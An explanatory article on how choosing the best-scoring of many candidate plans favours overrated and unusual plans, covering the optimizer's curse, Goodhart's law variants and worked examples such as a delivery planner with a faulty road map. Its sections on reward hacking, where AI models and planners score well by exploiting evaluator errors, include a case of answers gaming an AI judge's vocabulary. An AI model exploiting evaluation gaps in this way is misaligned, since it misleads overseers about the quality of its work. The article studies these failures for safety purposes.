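# Why choosing the best-scoring of many candidate plans favours unusual plans

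## What it means to generate many plans and keep the highest-scoring one

Many planning programs generate a set of possible plans, score each one, and carry out the one with the highest score. The plan may be a delivery route, an answer to a question, a robot's next movement or a piece of software. The score is only an estimate of how good a plan is, and the highest-scoring plan in a large collection is often one that the program has overrated. A wide search also turns up rare kinds of plan that the designers of the scoring didn't consider, and some of these score well for reasons unrelated to their quality.

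A program that generates many plans and keeps the highest-scoring one has two main parts. A generator produces candidate plans, actions or answers, and an evaluator scores each one. The number of candidates is the search breadth, usually written n. When the generator is a fixed AI model and the program returns the top scorer among n samples, researchers call this best-of-n sampling. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe it as a widely used method for language models. In that setting, the score usually comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict human judgements of quality. In other settings it comes from a verifier, a broader term for any program, simulator or model that checks and scores candidates.

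The method is now used well beyond text. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) sample up to 75 short movement sequences for a simulated robot arm, predict the result of each with a physics simulator, and execute the one that scores best on safety and progress combined. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat running many independent AI agents on one task and keeping the best result as one of two common ways to use extra computation. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced AlphaEvolve, which pairs language models that write programs with automated evaluators. Google Cloud now offers a commercial version and asks customers to supply the scoring function, including any operational constraints.

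### A delivery planner with a faulty map

Suppose a depot uses such a planner to route one van. A route's score is the number of minutes the planner predicts it will save compared with the usual route. A candidate's true value is how good it really is by the standard the planner's designers care about, which here is the number of minutes the route actually saves. The evaluation error is the score minus the true value.

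The planner also has a constraint, which is a rule that every plan must satisfy whatever its score. In this case, no route may use a closed road. The program looks up each road on a map and discards any route that uses a road marked as closed. The council has shut Quarry Lane because of a damaged bridge, but the map still shows it as open. This error is an evaluation gap, a systematic flaw in the evaluation that lets some kind of candidate score well without being good or permitted.

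The scores of ordinary routes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most values lie near the average and extreme ones quickly become rare. The standard deviation measures the spread, with about two thirds of values falling within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose the average is zero and the standard deviation is five minutes. A route that scores 20 minutes is far out in the tail, the extreme end of the distribution. Quarry Lane leaves town in an odd direction, so the generator produces a route over it only once in 2,000 tries. On the map, such a route saves about 30 minutes. In reality, the driver meets a barrier, turns round, and arrives 20 minutes later than by the usual route.

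If the planner generates ten routes, there is one chance in 200 that any of them uses Quarry Lane, so all ten are almost certainly ordinary, and the best scores about 8 minutes. If it generates ten thousand, the chance that at least one uses the lane exceeds 99%. The best ordinary route now scores about 19 minutes, so the planner chooses the forbidden one. The generator has not changed, and no part of the program searched for the mistake. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that keeping the outputs with high scores can be enough to concentrate the choice on an evaluator's errors.

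A heavier penalty for closed roads would not help the depot. Khattar and colleagues distinguish accepted unsafe choices, where the verifier predicts the violation but the task score outweighs the penalty, from missed unsafe choices, where the verifier predicts no violation. A heavier penalty can prevent accepted unsafe choices. Quarry Lane is a missed one, so no rule that relies on the same map can filter it out.

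### Overrated, atypical, worse

People often conflate three claims about this effect: that the winner's score overstates its value, that searching more candidates makes an unusual winner more likely, and that the winner is worse than the plan a narrower search would have chosen. Each claim needs stronger assumptions than the one before, and the delivery planner example shows when one can be true but the next false.

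Even without Quarry Lane, the winning route tends to be overrated if the planner's traffic predictions are a few minutes out in either direction. Suppose the true values of routes have a standard deviation of four minutes, and the errors are independent of them and have a standard deviation of three. Together they give the five-minute spread in the scores, because variances add (16 + 9 = 25). On average, 16/25 of the winner's score is then real and the rest is error. The best of ten routes scores 7.7 minutes and saves 4.9, while the best of ten thousand scores 19.3 and saves 12.3. The overstatement grows from about 3 minutes to about 7, a case of what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, but the depot is still much better off with the wider search. The errors matter because they differ between candidates. As Wahi points out, if every score were too high by the same amount, the ranking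 would be exactly right and a wider search would do no harm.

The winner can be atypical only if some rare kind of candidate has scores that reach further into the tail than ordinary scores do. An atypical plan is of a kind that the generator rarely produces and that the evaluator has seldom been tested on. It may still be an excellent plan. If the council had repaired the bridge, the same search would have found a real saving of half an hour that no dispatcher had thought of. Finding such plans is a large part of the reason for searching widely.

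For the winner to be worse, the rare kind of plan must also be bad enough to outweigh what the wider search gains elsewhere. That balance depends on n. The table includes Quarry Lane again and assumes that a route over it wins whenever the planner generates one, which is very nearly true with these numbers.

| Routes generated | Chance that one uses Quarry Lane | True saving of the best-scoring ordinary route | Average true saving of the chosen route |
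|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9 min | 4.8 min |
| 100 | 4.9% | 8.0 min | 6.7 min |
| 1,000 | 39% | 10.4 min | −1.6 min |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 12.3 min | −19.8 min |

Going from ten routes to a hundred is still worth it, but somewhere before a thousand the planner becomes worse than having no planner. This turning point would come at a larger number of routes if the penalty for meeting the barrier were milder or the road were rarer. A depot that never generated more than a hundred routes might never notice the problem. A wider search can also do harm in particular cases without doing harm overall. When Khattar and colleagues put deliberate errors into their robot's verifier, a wider search made the results much worse on some tasks but slightly raised the rate of safe completion across all 60.

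### Goodhart's law and two of its variants

This family of problems is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a regular pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Neither version explains why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Two of them, the regressional and the extremal, require only selection by score.

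In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the team will play less well than that trend suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the Goodhart effects and say that no inexact measure can avoid it. It corresponds to the claim that the highest-scoring plan is overrated.

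Extremal Goodhart is the mechanism behind the claim that winners become atypical. It occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One cause is a simplified model that was accurate enough over the ordinary range but fails outside it. Another is a change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low because the wind exceeds what it was designed for. The mistaken map entry for Quarry Lane is an example of the second cause, because the map is reliable in general but wrong in that one place.

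*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a post that preceded the four-part scheme, gives a small example of how abruptly a score can stop tracking true value. The options are the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. Each number's score is the number itself, and its true value is the remainder after division by 1,000. Score and value are equal except at 1,000, where the score is highest and the value is zero. Somebody who draws ten numbers and keeps the largest will almost always do well, but somebody who looks at all of them will always choose 1,000, which has the lowest possible value. Testing the score on a modest sample would probably not reveal the problem, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats the extremal variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one.

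Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if true values are normally distributed and the noise is independent and also normal, the expected true value always rises with the score. This simple kind of regressional Goodhart therefore cannot make a wider search harmful. In their experiments, true scores rose and then fell, and they expect extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats the measure as the sum of the goal and an error, but considers errors with a heavy tail. Very large values are far more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one. The paper finds that if the error's tail is heavy and thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores. Harm can therefore arise without a distinct bad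 kind of plan, provided that a few errors are enormous.

The other two variants are less relevant here. Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes to raise the measure and so breaks its link with the goal, but choosing from a finished list of routes doesn't change the routes. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent who manipulates the measure. It comes up mainly in arguments about very capable planners, as does Goodhart's Curse, a related term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. The historical objection seems fair, because Goodhart was describing a government's attempts to control an economy, which can react in a way that a list of routes can't.

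### Choosing among samples is different from training on the score

An evaluator can also be used to train the generator, usually through reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, the evaluator scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Best-of-n sampling does not change the parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model in this method as a reranker, not a training objective. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting evaluation error instead of doing the task well, can occur with both methods but arises differently in each.

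Selection can only return a candidate that the generator produced, so whether it finds a rare exploit depends on how often the generator produces that exploit and on the number of samples, n. Drawing n samples can multiply the chance of returning a given kind of candidate by at most n, so ten draws can raise the frequency of Quarry Lane from one in 2,000 to at most one in 200. Researchers also express the limit as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten samples and only 8.2 for ten thousand.

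Training has no such limit tied to the number of samples. If the depot rewarded its generator for high scores, the first few high-scoring routes over Quarry Lane would make such routes more common, which would lead to more rewards, until even a single generated route might well use the lane. Correcting the map fixes the selecting planner by the next morning, but the trained generator would keep producing routes over the lane until somebody retrained it.

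Even so, we can learn something about one method from results about the other. Gao and colleagues applied both to the same language models and reward models. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for a given change in quality. But at equal reward-model scores, the relation between score and true quality looked similar for the two methods, although true quality peaked somewhat higher with reinforcement learning.

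The boundary is not always clear in practice. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on combining verifiers, notes that repeated sampling followed by imperfect checking is now part of several training techniques, including the selection of synthetic data. A model trained on the selected outputs also learns any errors that raised their scores. AlphaEvolve falls somewhere in between, since it builds new candidates from the most promising earlier ones, and an exploit found by luck can carry over to later candidates within a single search.

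### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical proofs can establish what follows from given assumptions, for instance that a wider search remains beneficial with normal noise but not with some heavy-tailed noise. Finding out which kind of noise a particular reward model has takes data, which are scarcest in the far tail, where the answer matters most.

Controlled experiments come closer, because an experimenter can fix the generator and the evaluator, vary only n, and measure the winners again by a better standard. The conclusions then depend on how good that standard is. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, and they acknowledge that this leaves out any mismatch between the judges' labels and what people want. Khattar and colleagues had an accurate simulator to compare with, but they chose the size and type of the verifier's errors themselves.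 Their results therefore show what such errors do as n grows, but much less about how common they are in deployed robots.

Observations from working systems show evaluation errors that occur in practice. Wahi reports that, in a production system, a revised prompt raised the share of answers passing one of an AI judge's tests from 23.1% to 80.0%. The answers had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. This is good evidence that an evaluation gap existed and that optimization reached it, here by rewriting a prompt rather than sampling more answers. It cannot show that a narrower search would have done better, because the effect of n cannot be determined from a single case.

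Conceptual argument is the only way to study planners more capable than those that exist. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating their curves that far, since their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately and stronger ones might break the trend. Such an argument depends on its premises, and the most contestable is that a very wide search would reach the gaps in a safeguard before it reached permitted plans that score just as well.

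## Theory: how the winner's score and its error grow with the number of candidates

The planner's errors in the delivery example average zero, but its best-scoring route still saves less time than the planner predicts. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper for decision analysts, who estimate what each of a client's options is worth and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

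Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of exactly zero. The errors in the analyst's scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each score is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but the analyst recommends the option with the highest score, and that score averages 0.85. A client who believes the score therefore expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. With four options the average disappointment is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. The average disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so if that were $10 million, the client with three options would on average get $8.5 million less than expected.

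### Why unbiased scores produce a biased winner

The optimizer's curse doesn't require normally distributed errors or options of equal value. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Here, the best candidate is the one with the highest true value, and the winner is the one with the highest score. They may be the same candidate.

1. The winner's true value is no higher than the best candidate's. The winner's error, which is its score minus its own true value, is therefore at least as large as its score minus the best candidate's true value.
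2. The winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's score. The difference in step 1 is therefore at least as large as the best candidate's score minus the best candidate's true value, which is the best candidate's own error.
3. The best candidate's error averages zero, because the scores are unbiased and the errors have no influence on which candidate is truly best.
4. The winner's error is never smaller than a quantity that averages zero, so its own average is zero or more. It is above zero whenever the errors can lift some other candidate past the best one.

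The bias comes from the difference between the best candidate and the winner. Errors in the scores help determine which candidate wins, but not which one is best.

The bias is larger when errors can more easily change which option scores best. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but a programming mistake made the effect look too small, and they published corrected figures (Smith and Winkler, 2007). When neighbouring options are one standard deviation of the errors apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21, not 0.05. The analyst picks the truly best option 73% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second, so a client can expect some disappointment even from an analyst who is usually right.

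Errors that candidates share have the opposite effect. Several plans for one oil field, for example, may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each with a score that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst will then recommend an overrated option. If the two errors always match, the recommended option is overrated only half the time and the bias disappears.

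The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates. It equals that error when the candidates all have the same true value, so equal true values are the worst case for any given set of errors. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves a version of this for models whose scores accumulate over repeated trials.

### Earlier versions of the idea

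Several works cited in *The Optimizer's Curse* had already described the effect in particular settings. The best known is the winner's curse in auctions, which Capen, Clapp and Campbell discussed in a petroleum journal in 1971. Suppose an oil lease is worth the same to every company, and each company bids its own estimate of that worth. The company with the largest error then wins. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that even a bidder with a perfect estimate would beat nine rivals only if all nine estimated too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. A planner uses one evaluator to score many items, rather than many evaluators to score one, but a high error helps to win in both cases.

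K. C. Brown (1974) described firms that approve the investment projects with the best forecasts and later find that revenues fall short. Harrison and March (1984) called the gap between outcome and expectation "postdecision surprise". Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, applied the reasoning to people who hold different beliefs about which actions will succeed. Someone who picks the action that seems most likely to work has probably overestimated its chances. They will look overconfident to others and tend to blame failure on outside causes, even though they have not reasoned badly.

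### The highest of n random draws

When n candidates are equally good and their errors are normally distributed, the winner's average error is the average of the largest of n normal draws. The table lists this average in standard deviations, along with a common approximation.

| Number of draws (n) | Average of the highest draw | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
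| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

No simple exact formula covers every n, so people compute the middle column numerically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values up to n = 200. For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which agrees with the last two rows to within 0.01.

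The approximation √(2 ln n) is less accurate but shows why the growth is so slow. The chance that a normal draw exceeds a high level x falls roughly in line with e^(−x²/2). The highest of n draws tends to lie near the level that one draw in n exceeds, and setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/n gives x = √(2 ln n). Because x is squared in the exponent, each further step outwards takes more draws than the last. Going from 10 draws to 100 adds 0.97 to the average maximum, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73. From there to a million, each tenfold increase adds only about 0.54 on average. Under this formula, doubling the maximum requires raising n to its fourth power.

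The true average is always below √(2 ln n), and far below it for small n. Hu and Tang (2026) warn in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that with four draws the formula gives 1.67, when the right figure is 1.03. The formula is still useful as an upper bound. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves that the winner's average overstatement is at most s√(2 ln n), whatever the true values are, provided that the errors' tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The paper compares versions of the software around an AI agent, and the score from a single run of its 48-task benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.023. If that noise is normal, the best-scoring of ten versions, each run once, will be overrated by no more than 0.05 on average.

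### How much of a winning score is real

Candidates usually differ in true value, so part of a high score reflects real quality. Suppose that true values and errors are independent and normal, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The scores then have a variance of two and a standard deviation of 1.41, and the best of 1,000 candidates scores on average 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Because value and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of any given score on average, so the winner's true value is about 2.3 and the other 2.3 is error.

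The same reasoning covers unequal spreads and explains the share of 16/25 in the depot example. We can treat a route's true value as the sum of 16 independent pieces, each with a variance of one, and its error as the sum of nine more. All 25 pieces are alike, so each supplies 1/25 of a given total on average, and true value supplies 16/25. In general, if true values have variance V and errors have variance E, the real share of a score is

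λ = V / (V + E).

Statisticians call λ the reliability of the score. If m is the average maximum in the table above, then on average the winner scores m√(V + E), of which a fraction λ is true value and 1 − λ is error. Animal and plant breeders have long used this relation, called the breeder's equation, to predict how much of the selected parents' superiority will appear in their offspring.

In the next table, the standard deviation of true values is one, the winner is the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates, and the quality of the evaluator varies.

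| Standard deviation of errors | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

As the evaluator gets noisier, the winning score rises and the winning plan gets worse. A high winning score is therefore poor evidence that the search went well, unless one also knows how reliable the scores are.

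λ does not depend on the number of candidates, so with normal errors a wider search multiplies the winner's true value and its error by the same factor. This is why both grew in the depot example. A wider search also makes the winner more likely to be overrated. When true values and errors have equal spreads, the probability that it is overrated is exactly n/(n + 1), which is three in four for three candidates, ten in eleven for ten, and 99.9% for a thousand. Having a positive error is correlated with beating each rival exactly as strongly as beating one rival is correlated with beating another. A given candidate is therefore as likely to win with a positive error as it would be to beat n rivals instead of n − 1. That chance is 1/(n + 1), and adding it up over the n candidates gives n/(n + 1).

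Hu and Tang checked the split on language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, and a program keeps the best-scoring one if it beats the current version. The researchers divided a pool of 600 separate test questions in two, chose each round's winner on one part, and measured its real lead over the other versions on the rest. Across nine settings, with between 8 and 256 questions used for choosing, the normal formula predicted the real share of the winner's lead with an average error of 0.064. It overestimated that share when a few rewrites were disastrous. With only 16 questions used for choosing, the real lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured one, so in the worst setting almost all of the measured lead was luck.

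### Which part of the distribution the winner comes from

The results so far assume particular distributions of value and error. A description in terms of ranks does not. Let u be the share of the generator's possible outputs that score below a given candidate, so that u = 0.99 marks the edge of the top 1%. For a single random candidate, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of n falls below a given u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is the slope of that function, n·uⁿ⁻¹. (This assumes that ties are negligible.)

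With one candidate the density is flat, and as n grows it concentrates near u = 1. The chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of outputs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is just under 10% for ten candidates, 47% for 64, and practically 100% for a thousand. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that people usually grade reward models by their average accuracy over all kinds of answers, but a wide search hardly uses most of that range. An evaluator could be excellent overall and still have a fault in the top percentile, which supplies the answers users see.

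If Q(u) is the average true value of outputs at rank u, then the average true value of the best-of-n winner is the average of Q(u) weighted by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change the result. Gui and colleagues also use the weighting to show how hard a fault can be to detect. A fault confined to the top 1/100,000 of scores can change the average result of a 100-candidate search by at most a thousandth of the full range of true values. In a search of a million candidates, however, the winner almost certainly comes from the faulty region.

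Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, found a large effect of this weighting in image generators. They compared a model with versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they generated up to 128 images and chose the best by the evaluation score itself, so selection error played no role. On a hard test of complex scenes, one trained version averaged 0.18 with a single image, against 0.10 for the original. With 128 images, the original reached 0.61 and the trained version 0.56. Training had improved typical images but made the rare excellent ones worse or scarcer.

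### How far selection moves the output

The formula given earlier for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between best-of-n and its generator follows from the same density. The divergence is the average, over the outputs that best-of-n returns, of the logarithm of how many times more likely best-of-n is to return an output than the generator is to produce it. At rank u this ratio is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the winner of n candidates, ln u averages −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

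Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence, although many papers, including that of Gao and colleagues, treat it as exact. The counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one scoring higher than the other. Even if best-of-n returned the better output every time, the divergence would be only ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas the formula grows without bound as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each possible output is so rare that the n samples are unlikely to include the same one twice, as with long texts. Mroueh, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), extends the limit to a more general setting and derives similar limits for other measures of divergence.

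Hilton and Gao, in a post for OpenAI, describe the divergence as the amount of optimization that has taken place. For example, if one keeps sampling until an output falls into some rare set, and returns that output, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. A divergence of 10 corresponds to a set that the generator hits about once in 22,000 tries. In their experience, reinforcement learning could typically reach a divergence of about 10 on tasks such as summarization before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence.

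The formula depends only on n, so it gives the same limit for an excellent evaluator and a worthless one. It measures how strongly the search has selected, but determining whether the selection helped requires other information.

### Correcting the estimate without changing the choice

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence. Before looking at the scores, the analyst states a prior, which is a distribution describing how good options of this kind usually are. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the scores to give each option a posterior mean, its expected true value in light of the evidence. With normal values and errors, and a prior average of μ, the posterior mean is

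μ + λ(score − μ).

This shrinks every score towards the prior average. In the example with equal spreads, μ is zero and λ is one half, so the winning score of 4.6 shrinks to the correct 2.3.

Replacing each score with its posterior mean makes the expected disappointment zero, even when we choose the option with the highest posterior mean. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that this adjustment only produces new estimates, so choosing the highest of them should bring the problem back. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains why it doesn't. An unbiased score is right on average for a given true value, over all the errors that might have occurred, and picking the highest score spoils that average by favouring lucky errors. A posterior mean is right on average for a given set of scores. Since the choice depends only on those scores, the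 chosen option is still worth its posterior mean on average.

That guarantee holds only if the prior is right. An analyst who thinks that options vary more than they do will shrink the scores too little and will still be disappointed. Alternatively, the analyst can score every candidate twice, independently, then choose by one score and forecast by the other. Hu and Tang did something similar by testing the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that were not used in the selection. This removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although individual estimates were still off by about six percentage points.

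If the errors have the same spread for every candidate and the same prior applies to all of them, shrinkage multiplies every candidate's distance from μ by the same positive number, so their order stays the same. The top scorer also has the highest posterior mean, and no other way of using the scores would choose better on average. The winner being overrated is therefore no reason to pick a different candidate. Shrinkage can reorder candidates when some have noisier scores than others. *Decision System Engineering* and the other works on selection bias measure the winner's overstatement, but *Valuing Winners* (2026) observes that regret, the value lost by not choosing the truly best option, depends only on which option one picks and not on its estimated value. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point in a post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he describes the curse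 as an over-optimistic forecast and notes that the decision itself may still be good.

The forecast does matter when the winner is compared with an option from outside the search. Suppose the depot's generator produces routes that are on average ten minutes slower than the usual one. With the variances of 16 and 9 from before, a route that scores a saving of four minutes has a posterior mean of −10 + 0.64 × 14, or about −1. The driver should keep to the usual route unless the best new one scores a saving of more than 5.6 minutes. Hu and Tang derive this threshold in general form and apply it to their self-rewriting models, for which most changes after the first round were harmful. Over complete runs, however, the threshold did no better than accepting any change that scored higher. They suggest that, because the program reused the same test questions in every round, the current version's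 inflated score may already have acted as a threshold for the next.

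## Theory: why rare and poorly evaluated kinds of plan take over the top ranks

In the last section, all the candidates came from one population, and the evaluator's errors had the same spread for each of them. The winner was overrated but not unusual. Most generators, however, produce a mixture in which a few candidates belong to a kind that is poorly evaluated. A kind that makes up 1% of the output can still supply most of the winners if the search compares many candidates and the kind's scores extend further into the upper tail than ordinary scores do.

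### How often a rare kind turns up

If the generator produces some kind of plan with probability p, it fails to produce one n times running with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one such plan is among n candidates is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a certain kind of plan, a search of 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of including at least one plan of that kind. The chance rises to about 10% with 1,000 candidates and 63% with 10,000. While the chance is small, it is close to n × p, where n is the number of candidates and p is the probability that each one is of the rare kind, so a search ten times as wide is about ten times as likely to include one.

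The same formula shows why testing often misses such a kind. If the designers check the evaluator on 1,000 random plans from the same generator, there is a 90% chance that none of them is of the rare kind. But a planner that generates 10,000 candidates for every job will produce at least one such plan in most jobs. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one beforehand, the designers would have to check about 30,000 plans.

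The formula above gives the probability that a rare kind of plan appears among the candidates, which is an upper limit on how often that kind can rank first. How close it comes to that limit depends on its scores. If its scores follow the same distribution as those of other plans, each candidate is equally likely to rank first. The top plan then belongs to the rare kind with probability p however wide the search is, because adding candidates increases the expected numbers of rare plans and other plans in the same proportion. Plans like the routes over Quarry Lane outscore nearly everything, so they rank first almost whenever they appear.

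The chances of drawing each rare kind of plan also add up. If a generator can produce a hundred different kinds of badly evaluated plan, each once in 10,000 tries, then one candidate in a hundred belongs to one of these kinds. Correcting the evaluation of one kind leaves the other 99 badly evaluated. The calculations below use a rare kind that makes up 1% of candidates, which could equally be a group of rarer kinds like these.

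### A hidden saving

Meeting a constraint usually lowers a plan's score, so a plan that violates one undetected has an advantage over plans that comply. Suppose the depot requires a five-minute rest break on every route, but a fault in the checking program lets routes that cross the county boundary pass without one. If those routes are otherwise no better or worse than the rest, they score five minutes higher on average. The scores have a standard deviation of five minutes, so this is a bonus of one standard deviation.

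If scores are measured in standard deviations from the ordinary average, about 2.3% of ordinary routes score above 2, compared with 15.9% of routes that skip the break. The bonus therefore multiplies the chance of scoring above 2 by 7, above 3 by 17, and above 4 by 43. The bonus is always one point, but it matters more when the winning score is higher, because each further point along the tail of a normal distribution reduces the share of routes by a larger factor.

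This growth depends on the shape of the distribution. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) analyses other shapes in a model of competing firms, where a firm's performance is its skill, either zero or one, plus luck. The point of skill has the same role in the calculation as the missing rest break. The paper shows that the share of skilled firms among those above a rising threshold depends on the hazard function of the luck. This function is the density at a given level divided by the probability of exceeding that level, and it measures the proportional rate at which that probability falls as the level rises.

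For normal luck, the hazard keeps rising, and so does the value of the extra point. For exponential luck, the hazard is constant and the advantage stops growing. For long-tailed luck, the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and an extra point then makes hardly any difference. A distribution is long-tailed, in the sense used here, if a draw that exceeds some very high level will almost certainly exceed that level plus one as well. The Cauchy distribution is a standard example. The next table gives the factor by which a one-point bonus multiplies the chance of passing each threshold.

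| Threshold | Normal | Exponential | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With exponential scores, a kind that makes up 1% of candidates and gets this bonus never makes up more than about 2.7% of the winners. With Cauchy scores, its share of the winners falls back towards 1% as the number of candidates grows. A small fixed bonus is therefore most dangerous when very large random errors in the scores are rare. If ordinary scores already contain enormous random errors, those errors decide which plan wins, which is also a problem but doesn't favour the rule-breaking routes in particular.

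### A wider spread of errors

A rare kind of plan can also take over the top ranks even if its scores are no higher on average. Suppose 99% of plans have scores with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the other 1% have the same average but a standard deviation of two. The extra spread comes entirely from the evaluator being less accurate about the rare kind.

| Score above | Ordinary plans that reach it | Rare plans that reach it | Rare share of all plans that reach it | Draws needed, on average, for one such plan |
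|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 7% | 40 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 6.7% | 33% | 500 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 88% | 3,900 |

The rare kind of plan is just as over-represented among the lowest scores, but this doesn't affect the choice, because a search for the highest score discards those plans.

The shares above describe all plans that score above a fixed level. The rare kind's chance of winning a search over a given number of candidates is slightly different, because the winning score varies between searches. The next table gives these chances, calculated numerically, for a kind that makes up 1% of candidates.

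| Candidates | At least one rare plan is present | Rare plan wins: same scores as the rest | Rare plan wins: one-point bonus | Rare plan wins: double spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1% | 15% | 42% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 1% | 24% | 91% |

With ten candidates, the bonus helps the rare kind of plan slightly more than the spread does, but with a thousand, the spread helps it far more.

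The organisation theorist James March found this pattern in competition between organisations. In *Exploration and exploitation* (1991), he compared one organisation with N identical rivals, all with normally distributed performance, and asked when it would finish first more often than its fair share of 1/(N + 1). Against a single rival, only the organisation's average matters. As the number of rivals grows, its variance matters more, and in the limit its average becomes irrelevant.

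March also gives a reason to expect rarity and wide spread to go together. An organisation's results become more variable when it adopts a new technology, because it has little experience with the technology. A similar argument applies to evaluating atypical plans. A reward model has been trained on few examples of them, and the engineers who tuned a simulator may never have compared its predictions for such plans with reality.

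Unfamiliarity need not widen the spread of scores, because an evaluator might give every plan it does not recognise an average score. If the rare kind's scores had a standard deviation of one half instead of two, only about one rare plan in 30,000 would score above 2, and the kind would almost disappear from the top ranks. Such an evaluator would avoid the mechanism, though it would also overlook good unusual plans. This is less of a safeguard when there are many rare kinds. Even if the evaluator does not overrate unusual plans in general, it will give some kinds scores that are too high or too scattered, and a wide search will bring those kinds to the top while ignoring kinds whose scores are too low or too uniform.

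### Which kind wins in the long run

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a general theory of this contest. They consider problems whose answers are definitely right or wrong, and treat correct and incorrect answers as two populations, each with its own distribution of scores. Best-of-n returns a correct answer exactly when the best-scoring correct answer scores higher than the best-scoring incorrect one. The theory requires only two populations, so it also applies to ordinary and atypical plans.

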